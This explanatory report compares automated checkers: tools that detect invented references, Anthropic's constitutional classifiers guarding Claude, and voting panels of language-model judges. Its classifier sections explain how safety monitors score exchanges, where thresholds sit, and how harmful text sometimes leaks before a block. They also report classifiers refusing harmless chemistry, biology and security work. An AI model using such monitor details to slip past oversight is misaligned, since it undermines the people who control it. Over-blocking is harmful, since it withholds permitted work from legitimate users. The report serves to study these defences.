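GPT-5.1 with searches finds 29 more faulty references than bibtex-updater does, at the price of more than 4,000 extra false alarms.

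These figures may still be optimistic, because a 2% base rate is probably too high. GPTZero found its 100 invented references in 4,841 papers. If each paper has about 50 references, that is 1 reference in 2,400, or 0.04%. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 of bibtex-updater's flags would be right. GPTZero's count is a minimum, since nobody knows what its tool missed, and it covers only accepted papers. But Kim and colleagues also found a rate indistinguishable from zero when they checked real submissions. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is an audit of computing-education papers in which people examined 464 candidate references and confirmed 30 as invented, or 6%, counting only those they could verify.

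A checker with a 5.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an average of two or three references in a paper with 50 genuine ones. If the errors are independent, 93% of such papers would get at least one false flag. Even a 1% rate would put a false flag on 39% of them. No conference could reject papers automatically on that basis, and Kim and colleagues advise against it. They want a person to make each decision, with the search results attached to every flag and a simple way for authors to respond.

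The computing costs are small by comparison. Kim and colleagues report these fees and delays for one reference at a time. The fees are estimates from list prices, except for the programs, which cost nothing beyond the machine they run on.

| Checker | Fee per 1,000 references | Typical delay per reference |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | None | 1 second |
| bibtex-updater | None | 2.4 to 5.7 seconds |
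| GPT-5.1 alone | $1.55 | 2.0 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | $5.61 | 9.2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | $3.00 | 7.3 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | $5.00 | 2.4 seconds |

The cascade's cost is not reported. Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool cost about $13.25 per thousand references, and the cascade escalated 21% of references, so the cascade probably cost about $2.80 per thousand. That is close to the cost of asking Sonnet about every reference without tools.

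A conference with 10,000 submissions has about 500,000 references to check. Eight copies of bibtex-updater would take about 42 hours at the faster speed, and Sonnet 4.6 alone would cost $1,500. At a 2% base rate, bibtex-updater would produce about 33,000 flags and Sonnet about 88,000. At the $2 per flag assumed earlier, reviewing them would cost $66,000 for bibtex-updater and $176,000 for Sonnet.

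### What changes the error rates

A model's false-alarm rate on HALLMARK depends on the wording of the prompt. Kim and colleagues tried four prompts on 150 references, and changing the wording alone moved the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points for most models. GPT-5.1's rate was 58% with the standard prompt and 21% with a shorter one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Fewer false alarms usually meant fewer detections. With the shorter prompt, GPT-5.1's detection rate fell from 91% to 72%. The trade can still be worthwhile when few references are invented. When the prompt encouraged Sonnet 4.6 to answer "uncertain", its false-alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 1.5% and its detection rate from 91% to 67%. If 2% of references were invented, the share of its flags that were correct would rise from 13% to 48%. However, the 1.5% reflects a single false alarm in a small sample, and the model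 gave no verdict on 9% of the references.

#### Papers newer than the model

Many models treat unfamiliar papers as invented, including genuine ones published after their training data ends. In a test on 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 56% of the 2024 papers and 99% of the 2025 papers as invented. GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, flagged 28% and 57%.

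Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did much better, with false-alarm rates of 12.0% and 7.3%, about the same as for older papers. To test whether this was because the models had seen some of these papers in training, Kim and colleagues asked them to name each paper's authors from its title. Opus accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it could not name, so memory doesn't seem to explain most of its result.

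Reminding a model that its knowledge has an end date was of limited help. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on the new papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new references. It also answered "uncertain" for 53% of the old ones. On biomedical references from 2026, the date was the stated reason for 89% of the models' false alarms, for example that 2026 was in the future. The standard prompt did not state the current date, which would be easy to add.

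Databases can take weeks or months to add new papers, so searching them is not enough to identify invented references. Of 18 checkers tested on 35 genuine preprints from February 2026, 15 flagged every preprint.

False alarms are also more common for some venues than others. Averaged over the 18 checkers, the false-alarm rate was 44% for ICML papers and 9% for papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. All the genuine CVPR entries have DOIs, and none of the ICML entries do. People who cite recent work or work with incomplete records are therefore the most likely to be falsely accused.

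#### Models that change under the same name

Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 on the development set in May 2026 and again in September, with the same prompt and settings.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 75.2% | 90.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Flags per 10,000 references at a 2% base rate | 856 | 1,690 |
| Precision of flags at a 2% base rate | 18% | 11% |

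The reviewers' workload would have nearly doubled even though the conference had changed nothing. A conference tracking only Youden's J would have missed this, because J improved from 0.68 to 0.75. Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate also rose, from 12.7% to 16.1%. The researchers accessed both models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, so the cause may be the models themselves or how OpenRouter delivers them.

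An operator can detect drift by running the same few hundred labelled references through the checker at regular intervals. A program such as bibtex-updater can stay fixed at one version, but its verdicts can still change as the databases do. New records should mostly improve them.

### What counts as an invented reference

Conferences differ on which reference errors they penalise. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026's instructions treat a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found. A wrong venue or a swapped author list does not count. ICLR 2026 also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection but did not define them.

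Researchers also disagree about what counts as an invented reference. *Testing Our Foundations* uses the example of a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, which ICML would not count as hallucinated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that some studies use a yes-or-no definition while others use thresholds or weighted scores, which makes their results hard to compare. *CiteAudit* (2026), the benchmark closest to HALLMARK, makes all 2,500 of its faulty references by altering real ones. In some, the only fault is an added or missing author.

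The definition of an invented reference changes which checker is best. In four of HALLMARK's 14 types of faulty reference, the cited work is real but the venue or publication status is wrong, or authors are missing. These types make up 27% of the faulty references in its test set. Kim and colleagues scored these references in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It combines false positives and false negatives, and is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a random one.

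| Treatment of the four types | Cascade | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as faulty | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count them as genuine, so that a flag is a false alarm | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade loses its lead under the last definition because it flags 99% of these references, while bibtex-updater flags 60%. The researchers compared 20 checkers and settings, and 16 of them change rank. None of the three treatments matches ICML's rule exactly, because all still count a swapped author list as a fault.

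The first treatment suits a copy editor, who wants to find every wrong detail. Someone deciding whether to reject a paper for fabrication needs a narrower definition, and needs to know how a checker performs on works that do not exist. Among 72 faulty references from real incidents, Kim and colleagues classed 40 as complete inventions and only 4 as real papers with the wrong venue. For a conference with the same mix, bibtex-updater's results for each type imply a detection rate of about 96% instead of 82%. But the auditors who found those 72 were mostly looking for works that did not exist, so wrong details are probably more common than the sample suggests.

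## Classifiers that block harmful requests and answers

A classifier that guards a chatbot has to decide while the user waits, whereas a conference can hold a suspicious reference until a person has looked at it. Every false alarm withholds an answer from someone with a legitimate question. Anthropic has published error rates and costs for several versions of its *constitutional classifiers*, built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

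### From a written list to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the first version works.

1. *Constitution.* The developers write down, in ordinary language, which content they forbid and which they allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry.
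2. *Synthetic examples.* A language model writes requests and answers for the items on both lists. The developers then have them translated and reworded, so that the classifier learns more than one style.
3. *Training.* The developers fine-tune two language models on these examples, along with harmless requests from contractors. The *input classifier* scores the request, and the *output classifier* scores the answer.
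4. *Threshold.* If either score exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the exchange.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, gives an example in which the constitution allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Adding training examples based on the list of allowed content improved detection by more than 40%, probably because a classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry doesn't have to be as lenient to avoid blocking it.

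### Checking an answer as it appears

The output classifier updates its score after every *token* (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. This lets the chatbot display the answer as the model writes it. If the classifier checked only finished answers, a user whose answer took 12 seconds to write would see an empty screen for those 12 seconds plus the time the check took.

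However, text already on the screen can't be recalled. In a test with 10,000 attempts to obtain harmful answers, 117 answers revealed something harmful before the classifier stopped them. A long harmless answer also gives the classifier many chances to block it by mistake, since one high score is enough. Sharma and colleagues also knowingly gave up some accuracy for speed, because the most accurate design was harder to run token by token.

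### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores each of a million requests from 0 to 1, and 100 of the requests are harmful. The choice might look like this, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Block above a score of | Harmless requests blocked (false alarms) | Harmful requests missed (false accepts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 9,000 wrong refusals and lets through 8 more harmful requests. That is worthwhile unless a missed harmful request does over 1,125 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. Raising it further to 0.95 prevents only 900 more wrong refusals and lets through another 30 harmful requests, so it is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request does less than 30 times as much damage as a wrong refusal.

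Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most misuse within those limits. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers therefore largely choose the false-alarm rate of such a system, and a better classifier is one that catches more misuse at the same rate.

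### What the first version cost

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, because its developers had prioritized resistance to misuse. That rate is far too high for a product. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%.

The usually quoted figure of 0.38% comes from a third version, whose constitution covered only chemical weapons. It is the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, compared with the same model without classifiers. That equals 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, but the estimate is based on about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

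This third version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated that figure from list prices and the lengths of 1,000 real exchanges, rather than measuring it on working servers. The average request, including any earlier conversation and attached documents, was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so requests made up about 97% of the text the classifiers had to read. Making only the answer check cheaper would therefore have saved almost nothing.

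### A cheap first stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in three steps. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This improved detection but used 50% more compute than the previous generation, because a larger model now read the answers as well as the requests.

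The second step was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third as expensive as the main one reads everything and escalates roughly 10% of the traffic to it. Because the first classifier never refuses anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. By the cascade formula, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the main classifier on all traffic. The full system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer main classifier and more efficient software.

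The lightweight stage now accounted for 77% of the remaining computation, so the researchers also replaced it, using a *linear probe*. When Claude writes, it computes many internal numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

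The probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers do, so it would be a poor choice for refusing anything by itself. In the final system, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it.

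Other developers use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues describe systems at OpenAI whose first stage only checks whether a text is about a sensitive topic such as biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation discarded most of the picture.

### Refusals per million

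| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Queries refused | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The last row comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score real queries without affecting what users see. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Both papers give computing costs in their main results but no delays in seconds, although Sharma and colleagues list a short wait for the first word as a requirement.

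The 87% drop described in Anthropic's post, from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%, compares an increase in refused conversations with the share of queries flagged. In the table, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more than either of the two before it. Its main gain over the cascade is lower cost, though it also did better in tests of misuse.

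The rate covers every query the system flagged, although the post describes these refusals as "on harmless queries". So 500 per million is an upper limit on wrong refusals. The true number is probably close to that, because harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in a million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, 98% of its flags would still be false alarms.

Testers found the newer versions harder to misuse than the older ones, but Anthropic does not claim that any version is impossible to bypass.

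### Over-blocking in chemistry, biology and security

The first version raised many more false alarms on chemistry than on general traffic. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The classifiers apparently weren't capable enough to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer of these false alarms.

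In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests now went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, and the system told the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also describes this arrangement. Such a *fallback* makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, so it justifies a lower threshold.

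Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so fewer than 50,000 sessions per million had at least one. This is not comparable with the 500 per million above, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the fallbacks were spread at random, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or 2,600 per million.

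According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, users complained after harmless requests set off the classifiers and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

Anthropic replied in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It explained that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which Anthropic says leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

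The 85% figure is the drop in all biology fallbacks. The post gives no false-accept rate and states only that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary.

Some harmful requests can't be distinguished from legitimate ones by their text alone. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, relays the company's point that work on vaccines often relies on the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker could therefore send the same request, and even a person reviewing the flag may be unable to tell whether it was correct. Schnell described the same limit for detectors of AI-written essays, and both problems require more information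 to solve. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gets some of that information by checking who the user is, and gives verified professionals more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. But the system card for the same model defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, allowing something that used to be forbidden does not remove a false positive, so part of the 60% seems to reflect a change in the rules. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, and that the classifiers will still block some harmless work. They trigger less often than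 Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

### Why developers rarely use a jury here

Price is one obstacle to using a jury. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those rates, an answer in an exchange of the average length that Sharma and colleagues found would cost about 22 cents. For each juror at the same price, reading the whole exchange would cost about 20 cents. Three jurors would therefore add about 60 cents and nearly quadruple the bill, before any discount for text the provider has already processed. By comparison, the probe and its classifier add about 1% to the cost of the model they guard.

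A cascade could make the jury affordable. If the jury read only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates, it would add about 15% to the cost. But 55,000 people per million would then have to wait, and almost all of them would have asked something harmless. The three-model jury priced earlier from Li and colleagues' figures would take over 3 seconds to reach a single verdict, even on much shorter texts. A check on a live answer needs a new verdict every few words, so the system would have to repeatedly pause the answer or show text that the jury hadn't approved.

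Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a single judge, with written instructions for checking requests and answers. In one variant, it reasoned before judging. Every variant they tried refused more ordinary conversations, cost more and caught less misuse than the small fine-tuned classifiers.

A jury could also review the 500 queries per million that the final system refuses, and overturn refusals it considers mistaken. At 60 cents per review, this would cost $300 per million queries, and a few seconds' wait is better than a refusal. However, like TinyV's rechecking of rejected mathematics answers, it would also increase false accepts, which Anthropic fears more than false refusals.

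Cunningham and colleagues' final system pairs a probe that reads the model's activations with a separate classifier that reads the text. Their scores on attempted misuse were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so the pair has one of the advantages of a jury with a tiny fraction of the compute. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more misuse than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute.

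A jury is easier to run later, on stored records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms.

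## Panels of models that vote on an output

In 2024 the usual automatic judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was slow and expensive. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers worked at Cohere. The paper's judges and prices are out of date, but later studies have tested its case for panels.

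The researchers used six datasets of short factual questions, questions that take several searches to answer, and open-ended chat. For the questions, each juror saw a reference answer and marked the tested answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided the result. For chat, the jurors gave scores from 1 to 5, and the program averaged them.

The table shows how closely each judge agreed with human annotators on three of the question sets, measured by Cohen's kappa. The string match is a deterministic check of whether the model's answer contains the reference answer.

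| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets, but voting contributed little to that. On Natural Questions, Haiku alone beat GPT-4 by 0.122, compared with 0.136 for the panel, and on HotpotQA Haiku beat the panel. Part of GPT-4's deficit also came from its prompt. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

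They also argued that a mixed panel reduces bias. When GPT-4 judged chat responses, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth. In a panel, two models from other families can outvote the one that favours a model from its own.

The panel cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so it was seven to eight times cheaper. The saving came from using small models, and Haiku alone would have been cheaper still. By contrast, the jury of three frontier models priced earlier costs nearly twice as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. Verga and colleagues also claim lower latency, but they did not measure it.

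### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument for voting in 1785. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of voters *k*, the accuracy is

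$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

which gives 90.1% for nine such voters. The theorem also works in reverse, which is why a majority of lenient jurors would be worse than one of them at catching wrong database queries. If nine voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

Judges are independent if one judge's error on an item makes another's error on it neither more nor less likely. This condition is hard for language models to meet because they learn from much the same text by similar methods.

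### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

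Kohli marked each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between these marks for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items. With a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 17%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time.

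A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into effective votes. If *k* votes are equally variable and have a mean correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single vote. For *n* independent votes it is 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The nine judges on MNLI provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 for *r* = 0.391. Five of the judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four increase the number of calls by 80% but add only about 0.2 effective votes.

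Kohli also simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error rates as the real ones at three levels of difficulty. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
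| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member by two items in 1,000 on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other datasets. The juries that had to approve database queries unanimously also gained less than they would have if their members' errors were independent, probably for the same reason.

The nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Disagreement among annotators therefore does not fully explain the correlation between the judges' errors, although a judge that sides with a large minority of annotators is marked wrong. Human errors are also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten annotators supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

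Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made almost no difference. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became more alike (1.94 effective votes) and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini from the panel raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

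### What a unanimous verdict is worth

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 1 in 11 of those (90.9% accuracy). Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 1 in 5,000 of their unanimous items.

Unanimity is still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented. A team could use unanimity to decide which items a person should review. But if the team passed every unanimous item without review, about 9% of them would be wrong.

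Kohli then tried to improve the result by counting the votes differently. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires labelled items, changed the panel's score by at most 0.2 points on the four datasets. An older statistical method called Dawid-Skene estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. It raised the score by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, which is 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel, but lowered it by 1.3 points on MNLI. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

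Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. Weights proportional to accuracy have little effect because they are nearly equal. A judge with 84% accuracy gets only 12% more weight than one with 75%.

### Thirty-two newer judges

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on the same three datasets. Together, they provided 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine. By the formula, these figures correspond to mean correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine. One possible reason is that better models get the clear items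 right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the disputed ones.

A panel's votes can show how divided people are, as well as which label most of them prefer. If 60 people in 100 choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, the panel's votes should split in the same proportions. Li, Yu and Li calculated how many randomly chosen people would come as close to the full human split as the 32 models did. They found that the panel matched 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Even an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

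The choice of members mattered more than their number. The researchers tested every possible panel of five and of seven on the three datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, at least one panel beat the panel of the five or seven most accurate models. Swapping one or two members was enough. When the search favoured panels with diverse errors, accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 points. The swaps removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd.

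A less accurate judge can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes from the other judges. Suppose judges A and B both get the same 20 items out of 100 wrong, while C gets a different 20 wrong. A majority of the three is wrong on the 20 items that A and B both miss. If B is replaced with D, which is wrong on 30 items but shares only 5 of them with A and another 5 with C, the majority is wrong on only those 10 items, even though D is less accurate than B.

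The measured gains may be partly luck, because Li, Yu and Li chose and tested the panels on the same items. A gain of 0.10 points is one item in 1,000, and a search through thousands of panels will find some that are better by luck. On MNLI, only 85 of the 3,645 panels within two swaps of the top five were more accurate than the top five, which luck might explain. But on SNLI, two-thirds of the 6,475 panels within two swaps of the top seven were more accurate, so the top seven, though the obvious choice, does seem to have been a poor one.

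### A panel that beat all its members

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that outperformed every juror despite having few effective votes. The panel checked labels on 12,726 artificial product descriptions in four languages. If the text describes a laptop stand with a silver finish, for example, "colour: silver" is correct, "colour: black" is incorrect, and "weight: 1.2 kg" is unknown. Seven models judged each label with three prompts, for 21 verdicts per product.

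The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 verdicts carried about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three prompts for one model reached 89.9% on average, while one prompt for each of three models reached 91.8% with the same number of calls.

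The panel's 3.1-point lead over its best member is less certain than it looks, because the panel helped produce the labels used to score it. When the panel's majority matched the label the generating program had intended, as it did for 88.9% of the products, the researchers accepted that label without review. An expert decided the labels for only the remaining 1,416 products.

An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong, all in cases where the jurors had disagreed. This implies that about 2.1% of all the products have a wrong label that the key counts as correct for the panel and as an error for any juror who correctly dissented. Correcting for this lowers the panel's score to about 93.1% and puts the best single judge's between 90.0% and 94.2%. A second expert overturned only 5 of the 400, and at that error rate the panel stays ahead however the best judge voted on the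 mislabelled products. The panel probably beat its best member, but the margin is uncertain.

By the same numbers, 946 of the 1,416 labels the panel flagged as bad were wrong, a precision of 67%. The paper's figure of 98% must come from a different way of counting. The first expert's audit gives an estimate of how many errors the panel missed, which puts its detection rate at about 78% and its false-alarm rate at about 4%.

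The 267,246 verdicts cost $290.50 in total, or 2.3 cents per product. Reviewing the flags at the $2 each assumed earlier would cost $2,832, and reviewing every product at that rate would cost over $25,000. Scarinci and colleagues report no latency figures, but they warn that 21 judges may be too slow for anyone who needs results quickly.

### The average member and the best one

The studies seem to disagree about whether panels work, but they mostly differ in what they compare the panel with.

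| Test | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, three small models (kappa) | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| MNLI, nine judges | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Product labels, 21 judges | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

In each of these tests, the panel beat its average member. A panel beats its best member only if its gain over the average is larger than the best member's lead over the average. The gain was 4.5 points and the lead 4.3 on MNLI, and 7.2 and 4.1 on the product labels. The number of effective votes can't show whether a panel will beat its best member, because the formula uses only the correlation between errors and not how much better one judge is than the others.

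A team that knows which judge is best for its task can often use that judge alone and save the cost of the others. But teams usually don't know, and the best judge can change from one task to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's judges on SNLI, with 84.2%. On MNLI, which uses the same kind of question with different sentences, it scored 68.3%, well below both the panel and the best judge there, Qwen3-32B.

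Finding the best judge can take hundreds of labelled examples. Suppose two judges are about 90% accurate, one is 2.5 points better than the other, and their errors are as correlated as those on AlphaNLI. On about 12% of items, one judge is right and the other is wrong. With 100 labelled items, the better judge scores higher only about three times in four, and the team would need nearly 800 to be reasonably sure which is better. If people label items for $2 each, that would cost about $1,600, which would pay for many panel verdicts. A panel can therefore be the cheaper way to guard against picking a bad judge for a short job, but labels are probably the better purchase for a job that runs for months.

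### Juries that are stricter than doctors

For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues needed over 10,000 scores for diagnoses that AI models had made from the records of a South African public hospital. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of 300 patients and scored one AI diagnosis per patient from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and safety. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 then compared every AI diagnosis with the reference, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

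Other specialists rescored 30 of the 300 diagnoses to test how well doctors agree among themselves. On accuracy, the jury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original specialists' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second group's scores. The jury was also closer on the other three scales. However, a correlation of 0.40 on 30 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.65. The jury was barely ahead on accuracy (0.44 to 0.41) and safety (0.33 to 0.32) when measured by weighted kappa, which reflects agreement on the scores themselves.

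The study is more informative about models as judges than about voting. The three jurors ranked the AI models in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.92, so any one of them would have given much the same ranking as the panel. Unlike the judges of 2024, none of them favoured its own model's diagnoses.

The jury also scored diagnoses about one point lower than the specialists did, on average. If a hospital accepted only diagnoses that scored 4 or more, a diagnosis that the specialists rated 4 would typically get a 3 from the jury and be rejected. Averaging can't remove a bias that the jurors share, so adding more jurors like these wouldn't prevent the false alarms.

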